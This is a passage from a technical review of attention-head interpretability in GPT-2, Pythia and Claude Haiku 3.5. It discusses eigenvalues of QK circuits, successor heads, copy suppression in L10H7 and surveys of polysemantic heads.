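| cat | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| dog | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| red | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |
| green | −3 | −5 | 5 | 3 |

If all four words are available, "cat" gives 88% of its attention to "dog", 12% to itself and almost none to the colours. The positive eigenvalue raises the attention score for what the animals share, and the negative one raises it for their differences.

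A little algebra, which the L1H5 study does not spell out, makes the condition exact. For any two words,

$$s(x,x) + s(y,y) - s(x,y) - s(y,x) = (x-y)^\top S\,(x-y) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \big(p_i^\top (x-y)\big)^2 .$$

For "cat" and "dog" this is 3 + 3 − 5 − 5 = −4. Two words can each attend more to the other than to themselves only if this quantity is negative, which requires at least one negative eigenvalue. GPT-2's query bias adds a fixed amount to each key's score, but these amounts cancel in the sum.

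### Every head has negative eigenvalues

The L1H5 study found that 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues of $S$ by absolute value were negative, and suggested that these were the structural basis for self-avoidance. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, proves that nearly every possible head of the usual shape has equal numbers of negative and positive eigenvalues. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 of each.

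For a head with 64 dimensions, $G$ maps a space of at least 704 of the stream's 768 dimensions to zero, and $x^\top S x = 0$ for every vector $x$ in that space. The span of the eigenvectors of $S$ with positive eigenvalues can share only the zero vector with this space, so $S$ has at most 64 positive eigenvalues. The same limit applies to negative eigenvalues. If the queries and keys read from independent directions, $S$ has 128 nonzero eigenvalues, so 64 must be positive and 64 negative. O'Desky checked 9,512 heads in fourteen models and found no exception.

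Negative eigenvalues are therefore necessary for self-avoidance but cannot explain why L1H5 has it, since a head that attends to copies of the same word has just as many. Their size and direction matter. In L1H5, the difference between "cat" and "dog" must lie mainly along eigenvectors with sizeable negative eigenvalues, while the qualities that animals share lie mainly along those with positive eigenvalues. The sizes vary between heads. By O'Desky's classification, the positive eigenvalues outweigh the negative ones in 37% of GPT-2 small's heads, the negative ones outweigh the positive in 29%, and the two are roughly balanced in the rest. None of these figures depends on how the residual stream is rotated or how the head's keys and queries are written, but as O'Desky acknowledges, they do not show what a head computes.

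### The steering test

To test the mechanism, the author of the L1H5 study multiplied all the negative eigenvalues by a factor $\alpha$, rebuilt $S$ and recomputed the attention map, using 1.1, 0 and −0.5 for $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ fell, words attended to themselves more strongly, and they continued to attend to their own kind. The same intervention on the invented head gives these scores for the query "cat":

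| α | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Score for "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.1 | −5.1 |
| 1 (original) | 3 | 5 | −5 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| −0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | −3.5 |

At zero, the invented head ignores the second coordinate and merges "cat" with "dog". Below zero, it prefers the word itself.

Much of the result was certain in advance. The formula for self-scores shows that lowering $\alpha$ can never reduce a word's score with itself, in any head. The second formula shows that it can't reduce self-scores relative to the scores between two words either. A head with random weights would have responded in the same direction. But the semantic groups could have disappeared, and their survival is good evidence that grouping in L1H5 does not depend on the negative eigenvalues. The test changed only the attention map, so it doesn't show whether the model's predictions depend on self-avoidance.

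### Which kind of merging this rules out

If "cat" and "dog" had the same key, the query for "dog" would score them equally. L1H5 scores "cat" higher, so their keys differ in a way that affects attention. Their queries must differ too, because a single shared query could not score "cat" higher when the current word is "dog" and "dog" higher when it is "cat". L1H5 therefore doesn't completely merge the two words in its attention scores, though it still groups words by meaning.

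It doesn't refute every looser version. In the invented head, the query "cat" gives the two animals scores of 3 and 5 and the two colours scores of −5 and −3. The variance ratio $R$ is only 0.06, which looks like merging, yet the softmax turns the gap of 2 between the animals into a sevenfold difference in attention. Anyone who claims that a head scores the members of a class "nearly" alike should report the gap in scores as well as the ratio.

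The head might also merge a narrower class, the different spellings of a single word, by giving them almost the same key. This would explain why "red" avoids "Red" and "RED" as it avoids itself. The top-ten lists fit this idea but do not establish it.

The attention scores don't settle the output version of the prototype claim, because they don't depend on the OV circuit. With the same attention map, the invented head could write only the first coordinate of the word it attends to, or only the second. If it writes only the first, it writes 2 for both "cat" and "dog", which merges them completely. If it writes only the second, it writes 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", and the shared animal component is lost.

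Self-avoidance could be useful whether or not the head merges related words. If the head wrote the same vector for all animals, its output at "dog" could indicate that the text mentions another animal, but only if "dog" did not attend to itself. If the head kept animals distinct, its output could indicate which other animal the text mentions. The variance ratio of the head's outputs could distinguish these two cases.

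### The first layer, head by head

Another researcher worked through all twelve heads in the layer before L1H5 by hand, using the weights and almost no text. In the first layer's input, the token and position embeddings occupy largely separate parts of the stream, with about 55 of the 768 coordinates mainly carrying position. The researcher could therefore split every attention score into contributions from tokens, positions and biases, and examine each head's full 50,257 by 50,257 table of token scores. The method treats layer normalisation as a fixed linear step. In one worked example, this made the estimated scores 0.5 to 1 too low, but an error shared by all keys doesn't affect attention.

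The researcher sorted the heads into four groups. One group completes split words, one finds earlier copies of the current token, one attends to words that clarify the context, and the fourth contains only head 9. A separate analysis classified the same heads mainly by how their attention falls off with distance, and the two classifications only partly agree.

| Heads | Study by hand | Analysis by distance |
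|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | Find the missing parts of a split word | Detect known sequences among the last few tokens |
| 6 | Does the same for unusual names and code | Averages over roughly the last 50 tokens |
| 1, 5 | Find earlier copies of the token | Find earlier copies of the token |
| 10 | Finds earlier copies, and the referents of pronouns | Averages over roughly the last 50 tokens, but also finds copies |
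| 0, 2, 8 | Look for words that clarify the context | Average over roughly the last 50 tokens |
| 9 | Looks for moderately related words | Averages over roughly the last 50 tokens, fairly evenly |
| 11 | Possibly looks for context in gaming, fiction and technology | Unclear |

The researcher who worked by hand found less structure in head 11 than in any other and could only guess at its role. Its clearest peculiarity was that the token "Edition" had a score variance of around 100 across keys, twice that of the next-highest token, while lowercase "edition" was unremarkable.

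Head 9 resembles L1H5. When the researcher ranked all 50,257 tokens by the score head 9 gives them for a given query, the query token itself ranked 49,125th on average, so at most about 4.5% of tokens can rank themselves in the top half. The scores peak at a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the embeddings and fall sharply above it. Pairs such as "big" and "large" (0.65) and "car" and "cars" (0.72) are past the peak. For place names, the head mostly favours other places but tends to exclude a closely related subgroup, such as places in the same country. The researcher guesses that it helps to establish the scope of a text. For example, "Winnipeg" suggests local news if no distant place has come up, but a global subject if the text has just mentioned Tunis.

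In L1H5, the score peaks at a similarity of about 0.95, but this figure is less certain because most pairs lie between 0.6 and 0.9. The two peaks aren't directly comparable, since the first feed-forward layer has changed the vectors by the time L1H5 reads them. The low self-rank is good evidence against complete merging in head 9. The evidence that head 9 groups related words is weaker than for L1H5, because it consists of selected examples, and attention was fairly even in the analysis by distance when the current word was "the".

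That analysis models the combined output of heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 as a running average to which every token contributes its own vector. Neurons in the next feed-forward layer then add up small amounts of evidence from each token. This approximation roughly predicted when one neuron would respond to religious text, although individual predictions were off by about 0.5. So a neuron can evidently detect a class of text even if no head has merged the words of that class into a single vector.

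### Comparing a head with its input and with chance

A head can inherit clusters from the word embeddings without having learned anything about animals or colours, because even a random matrix roughly preserves them. When a random matrix projects 768 dimensions onto 64, the squared distance between two words is typically within about 18% of its expected value, so words that were much closer to each other than to the rest usually stay that way. A cluster of animals in a plot of a head's outputs should therefore be compared with the head's own input and with the outputs of random matrices of the same rank.

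The invented figures below show the variance within classes, the variance between classes, and their ratio for a set of animals and pieces of furniture.

| | Within classes | Between classes | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the heads | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Typical random matrix of rank 64 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Head A | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Head B | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

Head A has a lower ratio than its input, but nearly one random matrix in ten would lower it as much. With only two classes, the variance between them depends on a single direction, which a random matrix may happen to preserve unusually well. About two thirds of random matrices would give a ratio between 1.3 and 1.8, assuming the scatter within classes spreads over many directions. Head B lies far outside that range, so it largely merges the words. Without the first two rows, a researcher could only compare the heads with each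 other and might count both as evidence of merging.

Attention scores need a slightly different control. If the query and key matrices are random and independent, the head has no tendency to match similar words, because the score between any two words is as likely to be negative as positive. But similar words still get similar rows in the table of scores, so an algorithm that clusters the table could find sensible groups even in a random head. The L1H5 study used such an algorithm on 3,000 common tokens and found coherent clusters. These are weak evidence on their own, and the stronger evidence is that colours attend to colours, animals to animals and days to days.

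O'Desky uses random query and key matrices of the same rank as a baseline for the symmetric part of the QK circuit. In a random head, this part accounts for about half of the sum of squared entries. Between 76% and 99% of trained heads exceed that baseline, depending on the model, so the large symmetric part in L1H5 is not unusual.

L1H5's input explains its self-avoidance less than any other aspect of its behaviour, because a head that simply matched similar vectors would favour repeated words. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable reversal in Claude Haiku 3.5, where countries and their own cities have a mean cosine similarity of +0.17 in the residual stream but −0.47 between one head's queries and keys.

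A random head would show mutual avoidance in about half of all word pairs, if we define avoidance as a negative value of $(x-y)^\top S\,(x-y)$. The chance that twenty unrelated pairs all come out negative is about one in a million for a single random head, and about one in 7,000 for at least one of 144 random heads. The L1H5 study reports that its rules held consistently over hundreds of sequences, but it doesn't count how many word pairs show avoidance. That count would require only the weights and a list of word pairs fixed in advance.

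## Successor heads and a copy suppression head, tested on ordinary text

The evidence for L1H5 comes from its weights and from shuffled word lists, so it can't show what the head does in ordinary text. Two studies from 2023 tested heads on ordinary text. One examined heads that map "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "1" to "2", and the other a head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat an earlier word. Neither role is an example of the prototype claim, but both raise the question of exclusivity, which we can't answer from a list of well-chosen examples.

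### Scoring succession

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads that turn a member of an ordered list into the next member. They used a version of the token-by-token OV table in which each token's embedding first passes through the model's first feed-forward layer, MLP0:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues made the same choice for GPT-2 small in *Copy Suppression* (2023). When they deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after MLP0, the model's loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers seem to get a token's identity from MLP0's output.

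Gould and colleagues tested eight lists: the numbers from 1 to 200, number words, "first" to "tenth", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. A head succeeds on a token if it gives the next token in the list a higher score than any other token in the same list. A successor head succeeds on more than half of all the tokens. The team found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, but found none in GPT-2 Large. In Pythia-1.4B, which they studied most closely, head L12H0 scored eight times as high as the runner-up.

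MLP0 does not do the incrementing itself. When the team decoded its output directly, the successor ranked first less than 1% of the time, and "Sunday" typically gave "morning".

The score tests whether a head steps to the next position in a list, but not whether it keeps the lists apart. It compares only tokens from one list, so a head given "Monday" could still pass if it raised "second" more than "Tuesday".

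### Features shared between lists

To find out how one head can increment so many lists, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on MLP0's outputs, mostly for numbers up to 500. For each number below 100, they removed one feature at a time from the reconstruction and recorded which removal most reduced the probability of the next number. Numbers with the same last digit tended to depend on the same feature, with an average of 58.5% of each group sharing its most common one. This gave ten features, $f_0$ to $f_9$, one for each last digit. Applying the head to $f_3$ alone raises the scores of numbers that end in 4.

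An autoencoder can produce artefacts, so the team looked for the same structure in two other ways. They first trained a linear probe to predict a number's last digit. The probe's ten directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the ten features. Although the probe was trained only on numerals, it gave the right position (modulo 10) for 94 of 102 other tokens, including months and number words. The team also removed neurons from MLP0 one at a time. Among the 16 whose removal hurt succession most, the most common firing pattern repeated every ten numbers. The probe is the stronger evidence, because *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows that periodic patterns in number embeddings are necessary but not sufficient for a probe to recover a remainder.

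Vector arithmetic then tested whether the head uses these features. If the vector for "fifth" contains $f_5$, then

$$\mathrm{MLP}_0(\text{fifth}) - k f_5 + k f_7$$

should act like "seventh" for a suitable scale $k$, and the head should promote "eighth". It did. When the new digit was higher than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. The figure for months appears to include nine cases in which the old and new positions are the same, so that the edit changes nothing. Without them it would be about 42%, and no successful edit moved a month forward by more than three places.

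Edits towards lower positions mostly failed. The head favours later members of a list over earlier ones, and in two thirds of the downward edits to the numbers 20 to 29, the answer was ten too high. The ten features have no such bias, so Gould and colleagues conclude that the head must also use other information about size. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) models a number's vector as a part that grows steadily with the number, plus circular parts with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A head could use the steady part to distinguish larger numbers from smaller ones, but that study did not examine successor heads.

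The features could not steer days or letters at all, possibly because the team derived them almost entirely from numbers. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" by base-10 addition. It uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours, and converts the sum back to a circular form in late layers. This supports shared base-10 features in a newer model, but the finding is about addition, not a single head. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) also reports that a probe built for periodic patterns decoded days and months accurately, but because there are only seven days, each day probe had just six examples to learn from.

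### Whether a shared feature is a prototype

"2", "second" and "February" share $f_2$, so one might call $f_2$ the prototype of everything that comes second. The head has to promote "3" after "2", "third" after "second" and "March" after "February", whereas the output version of the prototype claim would require it to write nearly the same vector for all three.

Gould and colleagues propose that the vector for a token at position $i$ of list $s$ is a sum $v_i + v_s$. The head's output is then

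$$f(i_s) = W_{OV}\, v_i + W_{OV}\, v_s .$$

A successor head can't merge tokens by position, because its OV circuit would have to cancel the differences between lists, and the head would then treat "second" and "February" alike. It can't merge them by list either, because the circuit would have to cancel the differences between positions, and "January" would then give the same output as "June". The tokens share one component of their vectors, which is a much weaker claim than the prototype claim.

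The features encode the last digit of a position and do not distinguish the first month from the eleventh, so "second" is the wrong label even for that component. Gould and colleagues found that $f_1$ behaves like "November" rather than "January".

The team tested the sum by training two linear maps, one to extract a token's position and the other its list. Adding the position part of one token to the list part of another should give the vector of a third. For example, the position of "second" and the list of "January" should give "February". On 500 held-out pairs, the result decoded to the right token every time. This is weak evidence for a shared position component, because linear maps can learn to recombine familiar tokens correctly without one when there are more dimensions than tokens. Here the stream had 2,048 dimensions and there were only 1,041 tokens. Although the pairs were new,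 the individual tokens could have appeared in training.

Roman numerals are a better test because the maps were not trained on them. Transferring their positions to the other lists worked except for I, V and X, which are also letters. But when the team fed the recombined vectors to the successor head, it produced the right next token for only 12.5% of the Roman numeral cases, compared with 90% for the held-out pairs. Given the list of "one" and the position of "VII", the head produced "eighth" instead of "eight". This is the right position in the wrong list, so the maps had not cleanly separated position from list.

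### What else the successor head does

To test L12H0 on ordinary text, Gould and colleagues took 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, Pythia's training data. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average, then looked at where the loss rose. They sorted these cases by the token that came next and the tokens the head attended to.

Succession accounted for 38% of the head's reduction in loss, and 29% fitted no category. The remaining third came from three other behaviours. The head helps complete acronyms, such as "GS" after "Generalized Single Step Single Solve (". It also sometimes promotes a token that has already occurred, or a later list member that isn't next, such as "third" after "first". A variant of the measurement, which replaced the head's output with its output on random other text, gave 33% for succession, 11% each for acronyms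 and copying, and 10% for later list members.

So "this head increments" is accurate for list members but describes little more than a third of the head's usefulness. The model does depend on the head for incrementing. In each of 64 prompts that called for the next item of a numbered list, removing L12H0 lowered the correct token's score more than removing any other head did.

The percentages are shares of cases, not shares of the head's output. A case counts as succession if the next token is a successor and the head attends to its predecessor, even if the head also writes something unrelated there. Testing whether it does would require deleting everything from the head's output except its push towards successors and measuring what remains, which Gould and colleagues did not do for L12H0.

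Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave a succession task to three models with about a billion active parameters each. Removing the five candidate successor heads lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points in Pythia 1B, 81 in OLMo 1B and only 2 in OLMoE. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by an average of 21, 58 and 21 points, so the candidates' effect was hardly specific. Xu chose the candidates by how strongly they attend to the current token, whereas Gould and colleagues define successor heads by their OV circuit, so this is not a failed replication. Pythia 1B's top candidate gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and 7% to the current one. Xu's results show that an attention pattern is a poor way to find successor heads.

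### The rule for L10H7

Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found that L10H7, a late head in GPT-2 small, pushed against the correct answer, which made it look harmful. McDougall and colleagues explain this with a rule they call copy suppression, which has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
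3. It lowers the token's score, which makes alternatives such as "war" more likely.

The weights support steps 2 and 3. For 84.7% of GPT-2's tokens, the head's OV table shows that the token itself is among the ten the head suppresses most when attending to it. Chance would give about 0.02%. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". On OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, when the head gave a token more than a tenth of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of cases.

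For step 2, McDougall and colleagues used a token's unembedding vector as the head's query input, to represent a confident prediction of that token, and MLP0's outputs as the key inputs. For 95.7% of tokens, the highest attention score went to the token itself. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head could have just been matching similar vectors. But the match was much weaker when MLP0's outputs were both the query and key inputs, so the head appears to respond to predicted tokens more than to the current one.

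L10H7 therefore has to keep words distinct to suppress the right one. In 42% of pairs of attended and predicting positions, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of these pairs, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". Any merging is likely to be limited to such variants.

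### Keeping only what the rule permits

McDougall and colleagues also sampled examples in the usual way, from the 5% of positions where the head helped most, and found that 80% of the examples fitted the rule. Those positions supply half of the head's total benefit, so the sample does not cover the other half, or positions where the head does harm.

Suppose a head suppresses copies at one position in twenty and completes citations at the others, and the two roles have equal total effects on the model's predictions. Each act of suppression is then much stronger, on average, than each citation, so the fifty strongest examples might all be suppression, and a researcher who looked only at those would report that the head has a single role. If the researcher removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured the damage over all positions, they would find that half of the head's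 effect had disappeared.

The team ran such an experiment on L10H7, with two restrictions:

- The source restriction ranks the earlier tokens by how strongly the model predicts each of them at the current position, as read from the residual stream. The head's contributions from the top 5% stay, and averages replace the rest.
- The output restriction takes what the head writes from each remaining token and keeps only the part along that token's own unembedding vector, and only if it lowers the token's score.

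Both restrictions refer to the vocabulary, so rotating the residual stream does not change the result.

The team measured the damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Let $\overline{D}_{\text{rule}}$ be the average divergence from the normal model when only the permitted behaviour remains, and $\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}$ the average when the head's whole direct contribution is replaced by its mean. The share explained is

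$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{rule}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}},$$

and for L10H7 it came to 76.9% on OpenWebText. In the 1% of positions where removing the head matters most, it was 88.1%. Any other job that the head did often, and that affected the output directly, would have lowered these figures. Effects that pass through later layers do not count, but they account for the smaller part of the head's effect on loss.

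### What the 76.9% leaves open

The figure depends on the measure and on how much of the mechanism the experiment has to reproduce:

| What McDougall and colleagues kept or measured | Share of L10H7's effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Both restrictions, KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Output restriction only | 81.1% |
| Source restriction only | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions, net change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions, absolute change in loss | 45% |
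| Attention recomputed from the predicted tokens alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words and a fitted correction for each token | 61% |

L10H7 raises the loss at almost as many positions as it lowers it. These increases and decreases cancel in the net measure, but the absolute measure counts every change, and the rule explains less than half of that total. Some of the unexplained change involves tokens with very low probability. The head can change the score of such a token, which changes the loss when that token is correct, without much effect on the KL divergence.

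The source restriction is lenient. In a text of 1,000 tokens it leaves about 50 in place, and the head keeps its real attention weights for them. The main experiment therefore takes as given how strongly the head attends to each token. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention from the predicted tokens alone, they recovered only 25%. Including related words and fitting two numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. In most of the worst remaining failures, the head was attending to a capitalised word. They interpret these failures as copy suppression that their approximation missed, and say they can't predict exactly when or how strongly the head acts.

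The same two restrictions also preserved more than 50% of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. L10H7 scored highest, at 76.9%, but its lead over those heads is less than 27 points, so its score is better compared with theirs than with zero.

None of the later studies discussed here repeats the 76.9% measurement, but some are relevant to the rule. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) sets out two hypotheses about heads that favour a true answer when the prompt contains a false one: they suppress false statements in particular, or they suppress all copying, including that of true statements. McDougall and colleagues' rule makes no reference to truth, so it predicts the second for L10H7. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a form of copy suppression in small models where the suppressing head works alongside the copying head and cannot read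 its output. The three-step rule can't describe that head because it has no earlier prediction to detect.

McDougall and colleagues also left open why such heads form. One of their theories is that models first learn to copy too readily and then learn to correct this, and they suggested checking it in models saved at intervals during training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this for Pythia, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that occurs once. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the correct name in 32% of cases. Several heads already promoted the repeated name, while the head that later suppresses it gave less than 1% of its attention to that name's second mention. By the end of training, that share had risen to 93%. Giving the early model the finished head's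 weights closed 35% of the gap to the finished model's preference for the correct name. The same change closed 68% and 41% of the gap in two larger models.

The order fits the theory, but as Dahiya and Blondin acknowledge, the training data could also have produced it. They chose the suppressing head by its effect on this one task, so it is still untested whether the head suppresses copies in ordinary text, as L10H7 does.

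## Single heads that do several unrelated jobs

The best-studied successor head also completes acronyms, and succession accounts for only 38% of its useful work. These extra jobs complicate the prototype claim even for a researcher who only cares about animal words, because the vectors a head writes for its other jobs can overlap with the one it writes for animals.

### How a second feature distorts the first

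Suppose a head writes "animal" along a unit vector $u$ and an unrelated feature, "inside a quotation", along a unit vector $v$, and the cosine between them is 0.3. If the two features have strengths $a$ and $b$, the output is $au + bv$, and a probe that measures the output along $u$ gives

$$u^\top (au + bv) = a + 0.3\,b .$$

The probe picks up 30% of the quotation feature. It reads 1 for an animal outside a quotation ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) and 1.2 for a table inside a quotation ($a = 0$, $b = 4$), so the table gets a higher animal reading than the animal.

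Averaging the head's output over the animal examples doesn't remove the quotation feature's contribution. If that feature has strength 1 in 40% of the examples and 0 in the rest, the average output is $u + 0.4v$, however many examples the researcher collects. Subtracting the average for furniture removes the $0.4v$ only if the furniture examples appear in quotations equally often.

A second job can also hide real merging. Suppose the head writes exactly $u$ for every animal and nothing for furniture, but also adds $v$ inside quotations, where half the examples in each class occur. The variance within classes and the variance between them are then both 0.25, so the variance ratio $R$ is 1. Among the examples outside quotations, $R$ is 0.

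Someone who knows both directions can correct for the overlap. The probe $w = (u - 0.3v)/0.91$ gives $w^\top u = 1$ and $w^\top v = 0$, so it measures only the animal feature. In a head with 64 dimensions, such probes exist for up to 64 features if their directions are linearly independent. A 65th feature would put the head in superposition, and the correction could not work for every feature. An overlap of 0.3 can arise by chance. About 1.5% of random pairs of directions in 64 dimensions have a cosine above 0.3 or below −0.3, so if a head carried 200 features in random directions, about three would overlap with "animal" that strongly.

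### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated how many heads have more than one job. For each layer of GPT-2 small, they joined the 12 heads' averaged values into one vector of 768 numbers. They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on that vector, with 24,576 directions, or twice as many in two of the layers. Each direction $d_i$ consists of 12 slices, one per head, and the share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

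$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

For each of the 144 heads, an annotator took the ten features with the highest share, looked at the text that activated them and the words they promoted, and judged whether the features belonged together.

| Judgement | Heads |
|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 (9.7%) |
| All but one or two related | 8 (5.5%) |
| Two clear groups | 4 (2.7%) |
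| Polysemantic in some other way | 118 (81.9%) |

The paper's estimate that at least 90% of heads are polysemantic counts every row except the first. Treating heads with only one or two odd features as monosemantic would lower the estimate to 85%.

Kissane and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound, because a head with ten related features may also have an unrelated eleventh. L1H5, the head that groups colours with colours and animals with animals, was among the candidates for having a single role, but that is only weak evidence that it has no other.

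Errors in the opposite direction are also possible, because an SAE can learn meaningless features. Two of the researchers rated 30 random features per layer and could interpret about 80%. If each of a head's ten features had an independent 20% chance of being meaningless, only 11% of single-role heads would get a perfect score, close to the 9.7% in the table. But 57% would have one or two odd features, and the survey found only 5.5% in that row, so meaningless features alone can't explain the result.

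It is harder to settle how broadly to define a job. All ten features of head 5.10 promote words that suit the current topic. The annotator called the head polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but the paper concedes that "context head" might be a fair description of a single role. In a smaller two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found 586 features that belonged mainly to one induction head. Of these, 450 passed a behavioural test for induction, compared with 3 of 500 control features. Each such feature covers a particular next token, such as "board", so a reader who didn't know about induction might count hundreds of separate jobs instead of one.

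The share $h_{i,k}$ also depends on the coordinates chosen for each head's values, so a different choice could change the top ten. Multiplying each slice by the head's $W_O$ before measuring its length would avoid this.

The team checked one polysemantic head, 10.2, without using the SAE. Its features had suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. On synthetic text for each task, removing 10.2 raised the loss more than removing any other head in its layer. The features also suggested that induction head 5.1 needs a match of at least two earlier tokens, while induction head 5.5 needs only one. When the team took real examples of long matches and left only one matching token, 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43.

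These checks show that the features can reveal real behaviour, but for nearly all the other heads the conclusion depends on one person's reading. Removal experiments couldn't easily replace that reading. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing a head with several functions disrupts them all at once, so the damage shows that the head matters but not what it does. The review attributes this to superposition, but it would also happen if the functions occupied perpendicular directions.

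### Three jobs in an early head of Claude Haiku 3.5

Anthropic's HeadVis is a tool for viewing a head's attention and outputs across a large sample of ordinary text. Luger and colleagues used it to re-examine heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier studies had labelled on narrower tasks. One was an early head known for helping to compute the width of a line of text. It turned out to do three things:

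- From a newline, it attends to the previous newline. This is the line-width job.
- The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head attends from the second part to the first.
- In long words that the tokenizer splits, such as "interpret" + "ability", it often attends from the later piece to the earlier one.

Few of the examples the researchers browsed fell outside these three groups. They then took the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest and plotted its queries, keys and outputs with PCA. The jobs formed distinct clusters in all three plots, so the head probably doesn't treat the three kinds of token alike. But the clusters could come from the head's input, where digits, newlines and word fragments presumably differ as well. Luger and colleagues use PCA only to suggest hypotheses.

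To find out why the head attends where it does, they used QK attribution. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe the method. If the stream is a sum of features $f_m$ with strengths $a_m$ at the current position and $b_m$ at the attended one, the score is

$$s = \sum_{m,n} a_m\, b_n\; f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, f_n ,$$

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features miss. Each term belongs to one pair of features, and the largest terms explain the score. For years, the main pair was "current token is 1" at the attended position and the particular three-digit ending at the current one.

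This seemed to confirm that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cut-off, and neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown any sign of it. An attribution explains the score on one example but doesn't provide a rule for predicting the next. A label such as "joins the two halves of a year" would have passed every check except the test of every year.

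The head can also merge different years because of how the tokenizer splits numbers. A token's vector can't depend on later text, so after the same opening words, the "1" of 1776 and the "1" of 1945 have identical vectors. The head therefore writes the same thing for both years, apart from the strength of its attention. The shared vector need not represent a typical year.

### A head that may have one broad job

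The answer selection head is harder to classify. Kamath and colleagues studied it with questions such as "In what year did World War II end?", followed by three lettered options, with 1945 as option B. A "correct answer" feature is active on "1945". The head matches this feature with one for being about to answer a multiple-choice question, and copies the letter B to the output. The paper cautions that such labels describe a head's role on the prompt studied and may not hold on other prompts.

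When Luger and colleagues looked at ordinary text, none of the examples that activated the head most were multiple-choice questions, and PCA gave one continuous cloud instead of clusters. In examples involving sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers, the attributions had the same form as before, but the particular features were different each time. The key side had a feature that marked some content as relevant, the query side had a feature for being about to produce such content, and the OV circuit copied it.

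They then projected the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up close to it. The nearest ones marked relevant content in other kinds of text. These features were almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights brought them close together. This resembles the key version of the prototype claim, with "relevant content" as the class. When they did the same for a year feature in the line-width head, every close neighbour was also about years.

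Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer selection head has a single role, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to predict where the head would attend in a new text.

They also suspect that the role is high-rank, meaning that a few query and key directions can't describe it. Two sets of invented scores illustrate this. In each cell, the first score is for a head that attends to any relevant content, and the second is for a head that matches each kind of query with its own kind of content.

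| Current position | Attending to a correct answer | Attending to a sentiment label |
|---|---|---|
| About to answer a question | 6 / 6 | 6 / 0 |
| About to name a sentiment | 6 / 0 | 6 / 6 |

The first head needs only one query direction and one key direction, so its table has rank 1. The second needs two of each, and would need a hundred of each to handle a hundred kinds of content. The two heads may behave identically on ordinary text, because the multiple-choice query feature and the sentiment key feature never occur together. A researcher could still compute the missing scores from the weights, or write a text that contains both features.

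Kamath and colleagues report a case in which such mixed terms were weak. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", the induction heads matched "Mary" with "token after Mary" and, separately, matched features for names of aunts and uncles with each other. The two kinds of match interacted little, so the rank was at least 2. Both served the same prediction, "Sue", so high rank is not evidence that a head does several jobs.

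### Same-set suppression

Luger and colleagues found a middle-layer head harder to interpret. The tokens with the most attention were mainly places, along with people and teams, but the obvious relations between them didn't explain the attention. "Knicks" attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd and "Nets" did not, although he is better known for playing for the Nets. In sentences the researchers wrote, "Madrid" attended to Messi instead of Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and "Europe" attended to Zambia, the only non-European country on a list.

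The team therefore generated 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", in which one of the five cities was in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to that city than to any of the other four. Chance would give 20%.

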